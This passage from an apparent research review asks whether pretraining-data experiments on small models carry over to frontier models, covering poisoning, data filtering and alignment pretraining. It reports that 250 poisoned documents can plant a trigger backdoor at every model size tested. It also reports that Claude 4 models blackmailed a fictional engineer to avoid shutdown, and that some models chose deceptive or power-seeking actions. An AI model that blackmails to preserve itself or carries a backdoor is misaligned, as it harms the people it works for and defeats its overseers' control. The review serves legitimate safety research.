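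The jump may also be due more to higher accuracy than to a stronger effect of frequency. Small models get few of these questions right, and a model that nearly always fails cannot have a large gap. Suppose a model answers 83% of questions with frequent numbers correctly and 17% of those with rare ones, a gap of 66 points. Its odds of a right answer are about 24 times higher for frequent numbers. A weaker model that scores 9.0% and 0.4% has about the same odds ratio but a gap of only 8.6 points. The published table gives only gaps, so it cannot show whether frequency affects the larger models more or whether they are just better at multiplication.

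This result is observational, since nobody changed how often a number appeared. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, which could explain part of the gap at any model size. To separate the effect of frequency from that of ease, researchers would have to add or remove text containing particular numbers and retrain models at several sizes.

### Inserted test answers, facts and mathematics

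Bordt and Pawelczyk changed the training data in their shared runs at four sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Training on test questions and their answers inflated the larger models' scores more. The 179M model could answer some questions about the invented entities, but fewer than the larger models. The trigger that makes a model repeat its prompt worked even at the smallest size. The synthetic mathematics problems produced reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters.

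A researcher with only the 179M model would have correctly found the direction of the effects of test contamination and inserted facts but underestimated their size. They would also have concluded that the mathematics problems do not teach reasoning, which is wrong for the larger models. Each size had only one treated model, so chance could have distorted the trends, although Bordt and Pawelczyk note that several earlier studies also found larger effects in larger models. The pronoun swap also fits this pattern because it reversed the bias on WinoBias only at 6.9 billion parameters.

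All four models trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest had about 1,200 tokens per parameter and the largest about 80. The trend is therefore an effect of size with the text held fixed. Training larger models on more text would dilute the same insertions and might weaken the trend.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents that teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter with three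 seeds.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The 13B model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, so the poisoned share of the tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, which made little difference.

These results put the required number between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could have changed by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment detecting it. But if the attack needed a fixed percentage, the number would have risen more than twentyfold, which the experiment rules out.

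Whether the effect of poisoning stays constant as models grow depends on whether the dose is measured as a number of documents or as a percentage of the corpus. A given number of poisoned documents has nearly the same effect at every model size. A given percentage has a larger effect on larger models, because they are trained on larger corpora, in which the same percentage amounts to more poisoned documents. Any claim that an intervention has the same effect at every size should therefore include what was held fixed.

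The choice of outcome matters as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text harms a model's predictions of clean text, with no trigger involved. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training length. If $\epsilon$ is the share of corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

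$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}.$$

Both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage at any given share, but a higher $a$ means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Larger models could therefore be damaged more than small ones by heavy corruption but less by light corruption, and an experiment that tested only one level of corruption would not show this.

Halder and colleagues also derived the exponent exactly for a simplified problem, a form of linear regression on data with rare extreme values. If the number of samples stays in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$, where a smaller $q$ means more extreme values. If samples far outnumber parameters, it is $2 - 2/q$. For $q = 3$ the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the share of bad data to a tenth would reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 21-fold in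 the second. Language models are much more complicated, but the result is a reason to check the ratio of data to parameters before extrapolating the size of an effect.

### Orderings that stay the same

Some studies test only whether events happen in the same order at every model size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural and translating, in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' task orderings averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs. Copying came early in every model, and multi-step arithmetic came late.

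The correlations also contain evidence that size changes the order somewhat:

| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-13B | 0.72 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B | 0.79 |

OLMo-2-1B learned the tasks in an order more like that of a similar-sized Pythia model, which was trained on different text, than that of the 13B OLMo-2 model. Part of this similarity may come from the scoring, because tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place, and small models probably fail many of the same tasks.

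The stable order also depends on using a fixed threshold, such as 80% correct. The correlations dropped substantially when the researchers instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. A fixed threshold is a sensible way to define being able to do a task, but the resulting order partly reflects which tasks are easy for any model. PolyPythias found that the timing of broad learning phases was similarly stable across models from 14 to 410 million parameters.

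Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for a consistent sequence inside the network. He used a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal states occupy. If the states have singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how much they vary in each direction, then

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

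RankMe equals $k$ when a model's states vary equally in $k$ directions and in no others. Billa trained six transformers, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the harder tasks, accuracy rose only later.

Pythia models went through the same collapse and recovery. Billa ranked seven sets of test prompts by RankMe and got the same order at 160 and 410 million parameters. The orders at 160 million and 2.8 billion had a correlation of 0.964, which for seven items means that one neighbouring pair had swapped places. RankMe cannot exceed the number of prompts in a set, and the sets contained between 16 and 200, so some of the stable order probably comes from the test sets, which were identical for every model.

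Billa suggests that the collapse could help researchers anticipate a new ability. It does come before the ability in larger models too, but it gives little indication of when the ability will arrive. The collapse happens so early that it must precede anything a model learns later, and RankMe did not predict which of the harder tasks the model would learn first. At 2.8 billion parameters, the only evidence is one logical-deduction task. RankMe had recovered by step 1,000, but accuracy on the task was still 0% at step 10,000, then 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training.

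### Warming up on artificial languages

Pre-pretraining means training a model briefly on artificial sequences before it sees any natural text. A popular choice is strings of many types of brackets, in which every opening bracket is later closed. Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on these strings first let a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reach the same loss with 33% less text. They proposed that matching brackets teaches the model about nested structure, which helps it learn grammar.

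*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports tests of both the benefit and the explanation. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues trained models on four corpora, with and without 500 initial steps on brackets. Control models trained on ordinary text for those 500 steps, to show whether extra training alone would help. The table gives the average change on ten general tests, in points, after 21 billion tokens of text.

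| First 500 steps | 500M | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Ordinary text | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The general benefit persisted up to 3 billion parameters. In longer runs on one corpus, Marin, the average gain was 1.3 points at 3B and 0.6 at 7B. The smaller gain at 7B may not be due to model size, because the 7B model had trained on only 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the 3B model, and its gain was largest at the end of the run.

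The grammatical benefit was much less convincing. Scores on BLiMP, the test of choosing the acceptable sentence from a pair, rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and corpus, but only one gain exceeded the ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints. At 500 million parameters, a size similar to those in earlier work, two corpora gave small gains and two gave small losses. One of the losses was on C4, where Hu and colleagues had found an improvement.

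Model size does not explain why the grammatical benefit disappeared. The new runs used at least 12 times as much text as the earlier ones and much larger batches, and either change could have removed a short-lived advantage. BLiMP scores also fluctuated so much that they could easily hide a real benefit of a point or two. In the long 3B runs, the difference between models with and without brackets ranged from +3.1 to −15.5 points.

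Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that matching brackets teaches a model to find information from earlier in the text. Models trained on brackets got better at repeating a list of nouns they had already seen, in all 12 combinations. At 3 billion parameters, three artificial tasks that require finding a particular earlier item all helped. A fourth, which requires only remembering which tokens have appeared, lowered general scores by 7.2 points.

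The bracket-training results also include exceptions to the link between better retrieval and better general scores. On the OLMo 3 mixture, the bracket-trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved at repeating lists but not on general tests. At 7 billion, general scores were up by 0.3 to 0.5 points at the first three measurements, while retrieval had hardly changed. Better retrieval may contribute to the benefit, but it does not seem to be sufficient, or always necessary.

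With another kind of artificial data, the improvement shrank with model size on one dataset and grew on another. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of cells that change according to a randomly generated local rule, which a model has to infer to predict the next grid. On web text from OpenWebText, this improved perplexity by 8.6% at 400 million parameters and 5.8% at 3 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, the improvement rose from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion.

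The amount of training text may explain the opposite trends. Lee and colleagues list 9 billion tokens for OpenWebText, which would be 22 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 3 for the largest. On FineWeb-Edu, they trained larger models on more text, from 32 to 98 billion tokens. The effect had the same sign in all these comparisons, but the trend in its magnitude could reflect training length as much as model size.

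Even the sign is unreliable in some settings. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried four artificial bracket languages before training on English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch or Finnish. They used two tokenizers and three seeds for each combination. For their smallest network, the 48 combinations came out as follows:

| Tokenizer | Gain with all three seeds | Mixed | Loss with all three seeds |
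|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If pre-pretraining had no effect and the results were independent, each tokenizer would show on average about 3 consistent gains, 18 mixed results and 3 consistent losses. The Llama results are clearly better than that and the Gemma results are close to it, but the combinations are not fully independent because they share control runs. English, the language of the earlier studies, had consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations.

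Riazhskykh and colleagues wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into separate digits. A model using that tokenizer therefore had to match groups of digits instead of single tokens, which may be why the benefit was weaker. Changing the seed or the tokenizer reversed the sign of the effect at one model size. A researcher who ran one seed at each of two sizes could easily mistake such a reversal for the effect failing to transfer between sizes.

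### Which passages a large model memorizes

An aggregate effect can persist as models grow even if its details change. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a separate 2023 paper by Biderman and other researchers, tested whether small Pythia models could be used to predict which training sequences the 12B model would memorize. The 12B model memorized most of the sequences that a small model had memorized. But it also memorized many that the small models had not, and missing these is the dangerous kind of error for a developer worried about private text.

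If a small model memorizes $N_s$ sequences and a large one memorizes $N_l$, the small model's list can contain at most a fraction $N_s/N_l$ of the large model's. If those numbers were, hypothetically, 1 million and 5 million, the small model's list would miss 80% of the large model's sequences even if the large model memorized everything on it. A developer would do better to use small models to estimate how the number of memorized sequences grows with model size, or to learn which kinds of text are likely to be memorized, than to list passages that a large model won't memorize.

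Details of an effect can also differ between runs of the same size, as individual answers did in PolyPythias. Before attributing a changed detail to size, researchers should check whether it also changes between two seeds at the small size.

### Whether circuits recur in larger models

A circuit is a set of network components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on a particular task. One standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) then used that circuit to make accurate predictions about a different, harder task in GPT-2 Medium, and to find a way to correct some of the larger model's errors.

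*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the indirect object identification task (the one with Mary and John), the overall algorithm stayed the same even when the attention heads carrying it out changed. Larger models used more components.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits contained 29 to 32% of the network's connections in Pythia-70M but only 2.5 to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. This is consistent with the finding that larger models use more components, because larger models have many more possible connections. If that number grows roughly as the square of the number of heads and feedforward parts, the 1.4B model has about 57 times as many as the 70M model, so a tenth of the share would still be about five times as many connections. The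 extracted circuits also matched the full model's predictions less closely as the models grew, so a circuit gives a less complete account of a larger model.

How a circuit is distributed within a model may depend more on the model's architecture than on its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three kinds of circuit at six sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. One or two heads dominated each circuit in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, while circuits spread over tens or hundreds of heads in models with ordinary multi-head attention. The two groups probably came from different public model families. If so, they also differed in training data, and attention type may not be the only cause.

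For simple tasks, an algorithm found in a small model is a reasonable hypothesis about a larger one, but researchers have to search again for the components that carry it out. These studies don't show that an intervention works by the same mechanism at both sizes, because they examined ordinary models rather than treated and control arms. To test that, researchers could look for the circuit in both arms at each size. For example, they could check whether removing a grammatical construction from the corpus weakens the same algorithm in a 100M model and a 1B model.

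### Task difficulty relative to the model

Billa proposes that the important variable is how hard a task is for a given model, not the model's size alone. He uses this to explain when the collapse in RankMe comes well before an ability appears, but it also explains several other results. A model too small to use the mathematics problems learned nothing measurable from them. Every model that Souly and colleagues tried could evidently learn their trigger, so the required dose hardly changed across them.

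If frequency effects are largest when a model can do a task only some of the time, then on an easy task they should appear in small models and vanish in larger ones, the opposite of the multiplication result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this pattern on a simple task. Pythia-70M's accuracy rose from 30% to 67% as the tokens involved became more common, and it was the only model with a statistically significant frequency effect. All the larger models were at least 92.9% accurate however rare the tokens were.

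Pythia's checkpoints also support this explanation. After 13,000 steps, the 12B model had a multiplication gap of 13.2 points with four examples, about the same as the fully trained 1B model's 12.8. The 12B model's gap widened to 75.6 points only with further training. A fuller test would compare models of different sizes at checkpoints where their overall accuracy is equal. If their gaps were also equal, competence would explain the apparent threshold at 2.8 billion parameters. A wider gap in the larger model would mean that size has a separate effect.

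The same reasoning predicts that some growing effects will eventually shrink. A model that already gets 95% of the test questions right can gain at most 5 points from test answers inserted into its training data, however well it memorizes them. But difficulty does not explain why a new seed changes the sign of pre-pretraining's effect in a model of the same size trained on the same text. The remedy there is to run more seeds at the small size before training a larger model.

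## How far the findings reach towards frontier models

The poisoning experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and most other controlled experiments used far smaller models. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take much more compute, but developers rarely publish how much. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the company has confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning after pretraining. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them.

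The table compares this ceiling with some public runs. The ratios are calculated from published model sizes and the $6PD$ rule and do not come from Anthropic.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | $10^{26}$ is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, largest size | 1 billion | 100 billion | $6.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 170,000 |
| Shared OLMo run, largest size | 2.7 billion | 210 billion | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 29,000 |
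| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 4,600 |
| Olmicro, largest size, main stage | 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | $8.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 1,200 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 16 |

Apertus comes closest, but it has no separate control run.

DataDecide's small models ranked about 80% of corpus pairs in the same order as its 1B-parameter models, which were trained with 50 times the compute. Reaching $10^{26}$ operations from there would take about three more 50-fold increases. If each increase reversed a fifth of the pairs at random, the 1B ranking would match the ranking after three increases on only 61% of pairs. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because noise in the 1B scores caused some of the original reversals, and the gaps between corpora widened as models grew in the open-sci-ref runs. But nobody has published the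 large runs needed to check.

Such runs would be expensive. By Denain and Wu's formula, one extra arm at $10^{26}$ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million.

Counting operations also understates how far apart the models are. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). If a 2026 training recipe were ten times as efficient per operation as Pythia's, the effective compute gap from Pythia-12B would be 46,000-fold.

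### Frontier models are also built differently

Outsiders do not know what text most frontier models trained on. An outside researcher may show that a phrase in the Pile causes some behavior in Pythia, but cannot check how often that phrase appears in Claude's training data.

Developers also train on text that other models have written. Such text can restate one idea in thousands of wordings, which makes the idea harder to remove from a corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model could still reproduce most of the passages whose exact copies they had deleted, and deletion would probably miss more in a corpus full of paraphrases.

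Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so "model size" can mean either the total number of parameters or the number used per token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token takes about as much compute as an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model. Pythia showed that larger models memorize more, but its models use every parameter for every token. Its results therefore cannot show whether memorization in a mixture of experts would depend on the total number of parameters or the number used per token.

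Finally, people rarely use a frontier model straight out of pretraining. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, which has the model produce answers and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate process, which began with filtering harmful material out of the pretraining text. Beam's developers then trained a separate safety model from the pretrained checkpoint, using its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and merged it with a model trained for ability by large-scale reinforcement learning. Any effect of the original filter on the finished model's behavior would have had to survive all these later stages.

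### Whether differences from pretraining survive later training

Write $M_D$ for a model pretrained on corpus $D$, $R$ for the later training and $Y$ for a score. Most controlled suites measure

$$Y(M_{D'}) - Y(M_D), \qquad \text{while users of a finished model experience} \qquad Y(R(M_{D'})) - Y(R(M_D)).$$

The second difference may be smaller or larger than the first, or have the opposite sign.

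In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters to study how the stages of training interact. They pretrained the models on FineWeb-Edu, continued pretraining on mathematical web text, fine-tuned on mathematics problems with solutions, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

Pretraining 1B models on more than 80 billion tokens brought little further gain in mathematics. The researchers had each fine-tuned model answer every question 16 times and took its most common answer. Accuracy was 8% after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15% after 80 billion and 17% after 320 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, but pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens still brought almost no benefit.

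A larger model still had an advantage, provided that pretraining had gone on long enough. The table shows the percentage of mathematics questions answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Pretraining tokens | 1B, fine-tuned | 1B, after reinforcement learning | 4B, fine-tuned | 4B, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

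When trained on 160 billion tokens, the larger model led the smaller one by 9.2 points after fine-tuning and 10.3 after reinforcement learning. When trained on 80 billion, it was slightly behind at both stages. A group that could afford only the shorter runs would have concluded that size does not help.

Fine-tuning can also widen a difference that was small before. Qi and colleagues compared a model trained for 40 billion tokens in total with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run, when the learning rate was still high. The two averaged 49.4% and 49.1% on ordinary multiple-choice tests. After identical fine-tuning, the first model solved 18.0% of easy competition problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the second solved 9.4%. Researchers who fine-tune intermediate Pythia or OLMo checkpoints to study how abilities develop could easily mistake this effect of the learning-rate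 schedule for a lack of knowledge.

The content of earlier training also mattered. A 1B model trained without the mathematical web text solved 6.0% of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning, while one trained on 42 billion tokens of it, mixed with 8 billion of general text, solved 21.0%. Without that stage, reinforcement learning sometimes lowered scores. But this was a large amount of text about the tested skill, used shortly before fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about whether the effect of changing a few thousand documents early in pretraining would survive later training. Qi and colleagues also note that they studied only reasoning tasks and one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

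### The largest public contrasts in training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be kept ignorant of a dangerous subject. They trained models with Pythia-6.9B's architecture on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. One run takes about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly as many as training Pythia-12B.

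Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier during the last 50 billion tokens to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The researchers replaced what they removed, partly with harmless scientific text, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

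Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities.

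When the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out, the filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. This is the best public evidence that a change to pretraining data can outlast further training. However, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the pretraining text, and the team did not train the models to follow instructions. The result also concerns missing knowledge, which later training cannot easily restore unless it supplies the same facts, while a tendency or attitude may be easier to overwrite.

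Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave. They used the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model as a control and trained three more models of the same size, at about 20,000 H100 hours per run. They filtered most discussion of AI out of the first model's training data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the text. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they resisted the temptation to do so.

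Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was deceptive or power-seeking. The table shows how often the models chose the deceptive or power-seeking one before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered (%) | Situations not covered (%) |
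|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still clearly did better afterward, choosing the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

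The harm from bad examples did not last through post-training, after which the model trained on them behaved better than the unfiltered one. A researcher who tested only the base models would have wrongly concluded that bad examples made the finished model worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. They trained only one model per condition, though, and their error bars cover only different wordings of the prompts, so a different seed might have changed the result. They also used no reinforcement learning.

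Their study adds to the evidence on partial retraining. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training was a good substitute for a full run with the examples throughout. After post-training, the late version made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the full run, and it used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

Later training can also undo part of what filtering achieved. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators with up to 3.6 billion parameters, found that fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures increased unsafe output in every data condition. Measurements taken before fine-tuning can therefore underestimate how much unsafe output a model will produce afterwards, although the differences between conditions may remain.

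### What laboratories have published

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of models that Anthropic researchers trained from scratch with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the distance to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge of the subject for filtering to remove. There would be much more to remove in a frontier model, which may also be better at inferring missing facts from the remaining text.

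A synthetic test can be a poor guide to how well a filter will work. In this work, the classifier that best recognized harmful documents in a synthetic test did poorly on real pretraining text. Adding it as a second filtering step produced a model with slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or had merely failed to replace what the models had learned in pretraining. They favor the second explanation and suspect that the models learned from science fiction how AI characters behave. Misbehavior was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits their view.

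They trained existing base models on synthetic documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI characters, rather than pretraining a model without science fiction. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment with a smaller model the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. These results show that adding documents can change the behavior, but they don't establish that documents in the original training data caused it. The pronoun swap in Pythia left the same question open. Tice and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. When they removed discussion of AI from the training data, a 6.9B model chose fewer bad actions, but that model is far too weak to plan a blackmail attempt.

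*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that the documents a model trains on earlier affect the result of post-training. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had trained on beforehand.

### What laboratories' reliance on small runs shows

The way laboratories develop models gives some reason for optimism that findings from small models transfer to frontier models. Laboratories routinely use smaller runs to choose between recipes, then spend very large sums based on the results. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If small experiments usually led developers to the wrong choices, frontier models would probably not have improved so steadily.

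Even if all of this is correct, a small suite may not explain a large model's behavior. Most of these decisions concern loss or average scores, and a developer can benefit from choosing the better corpus without knowing why it is better. Loss is also measured before reinforcement learning, so forecasting it accurately does not ensure that a developer can predict which habits later training will add or remove.

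The sceptics have the stronger case on why a particular behavior arose. Past successes in scaling support carrying broad rankings over from small models to larger ones, but an explanation of blackmail has to hold for one narrow behavior, in a larger model, after post-training. Interventions fall somewhere between rankings and explanations, because a remedy can work on a larger model even if the explanation that inspired it is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues developed their methods mainly on Anthropic's small and medium models, then applied them to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, though they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

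### Evidence that remains inside laboratories

The most informative evidence would be a record of what developers predicted from small runs before each large one, including the predictions that failed, because published successes alone cannot show how often the method works. For questions about behavior, outsiders would also need results from making the same change to the data for models of several sizes, before and after post-training. Chen and colleagues report results for what they call a medium-sized model, but they don't give its parameter count or any results after post-training. Other developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the outcome.

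Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep such results private, and these can limit even an invited evaluator. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Details of which training text works best would presumably be just as sensitive.

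Outside evaluators could still check some claims without publishing the recipes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators could, for example, report how often small runs had predicted the sign of an effect while keeping the data private.

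A laboratory that already filters its pretraining text could also compare models with and without the removed text, without training a second model from scratch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the removed text back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. Giving both models the same post-training would show whether the difference between them persists in a frontier model, but only for text added late in training.
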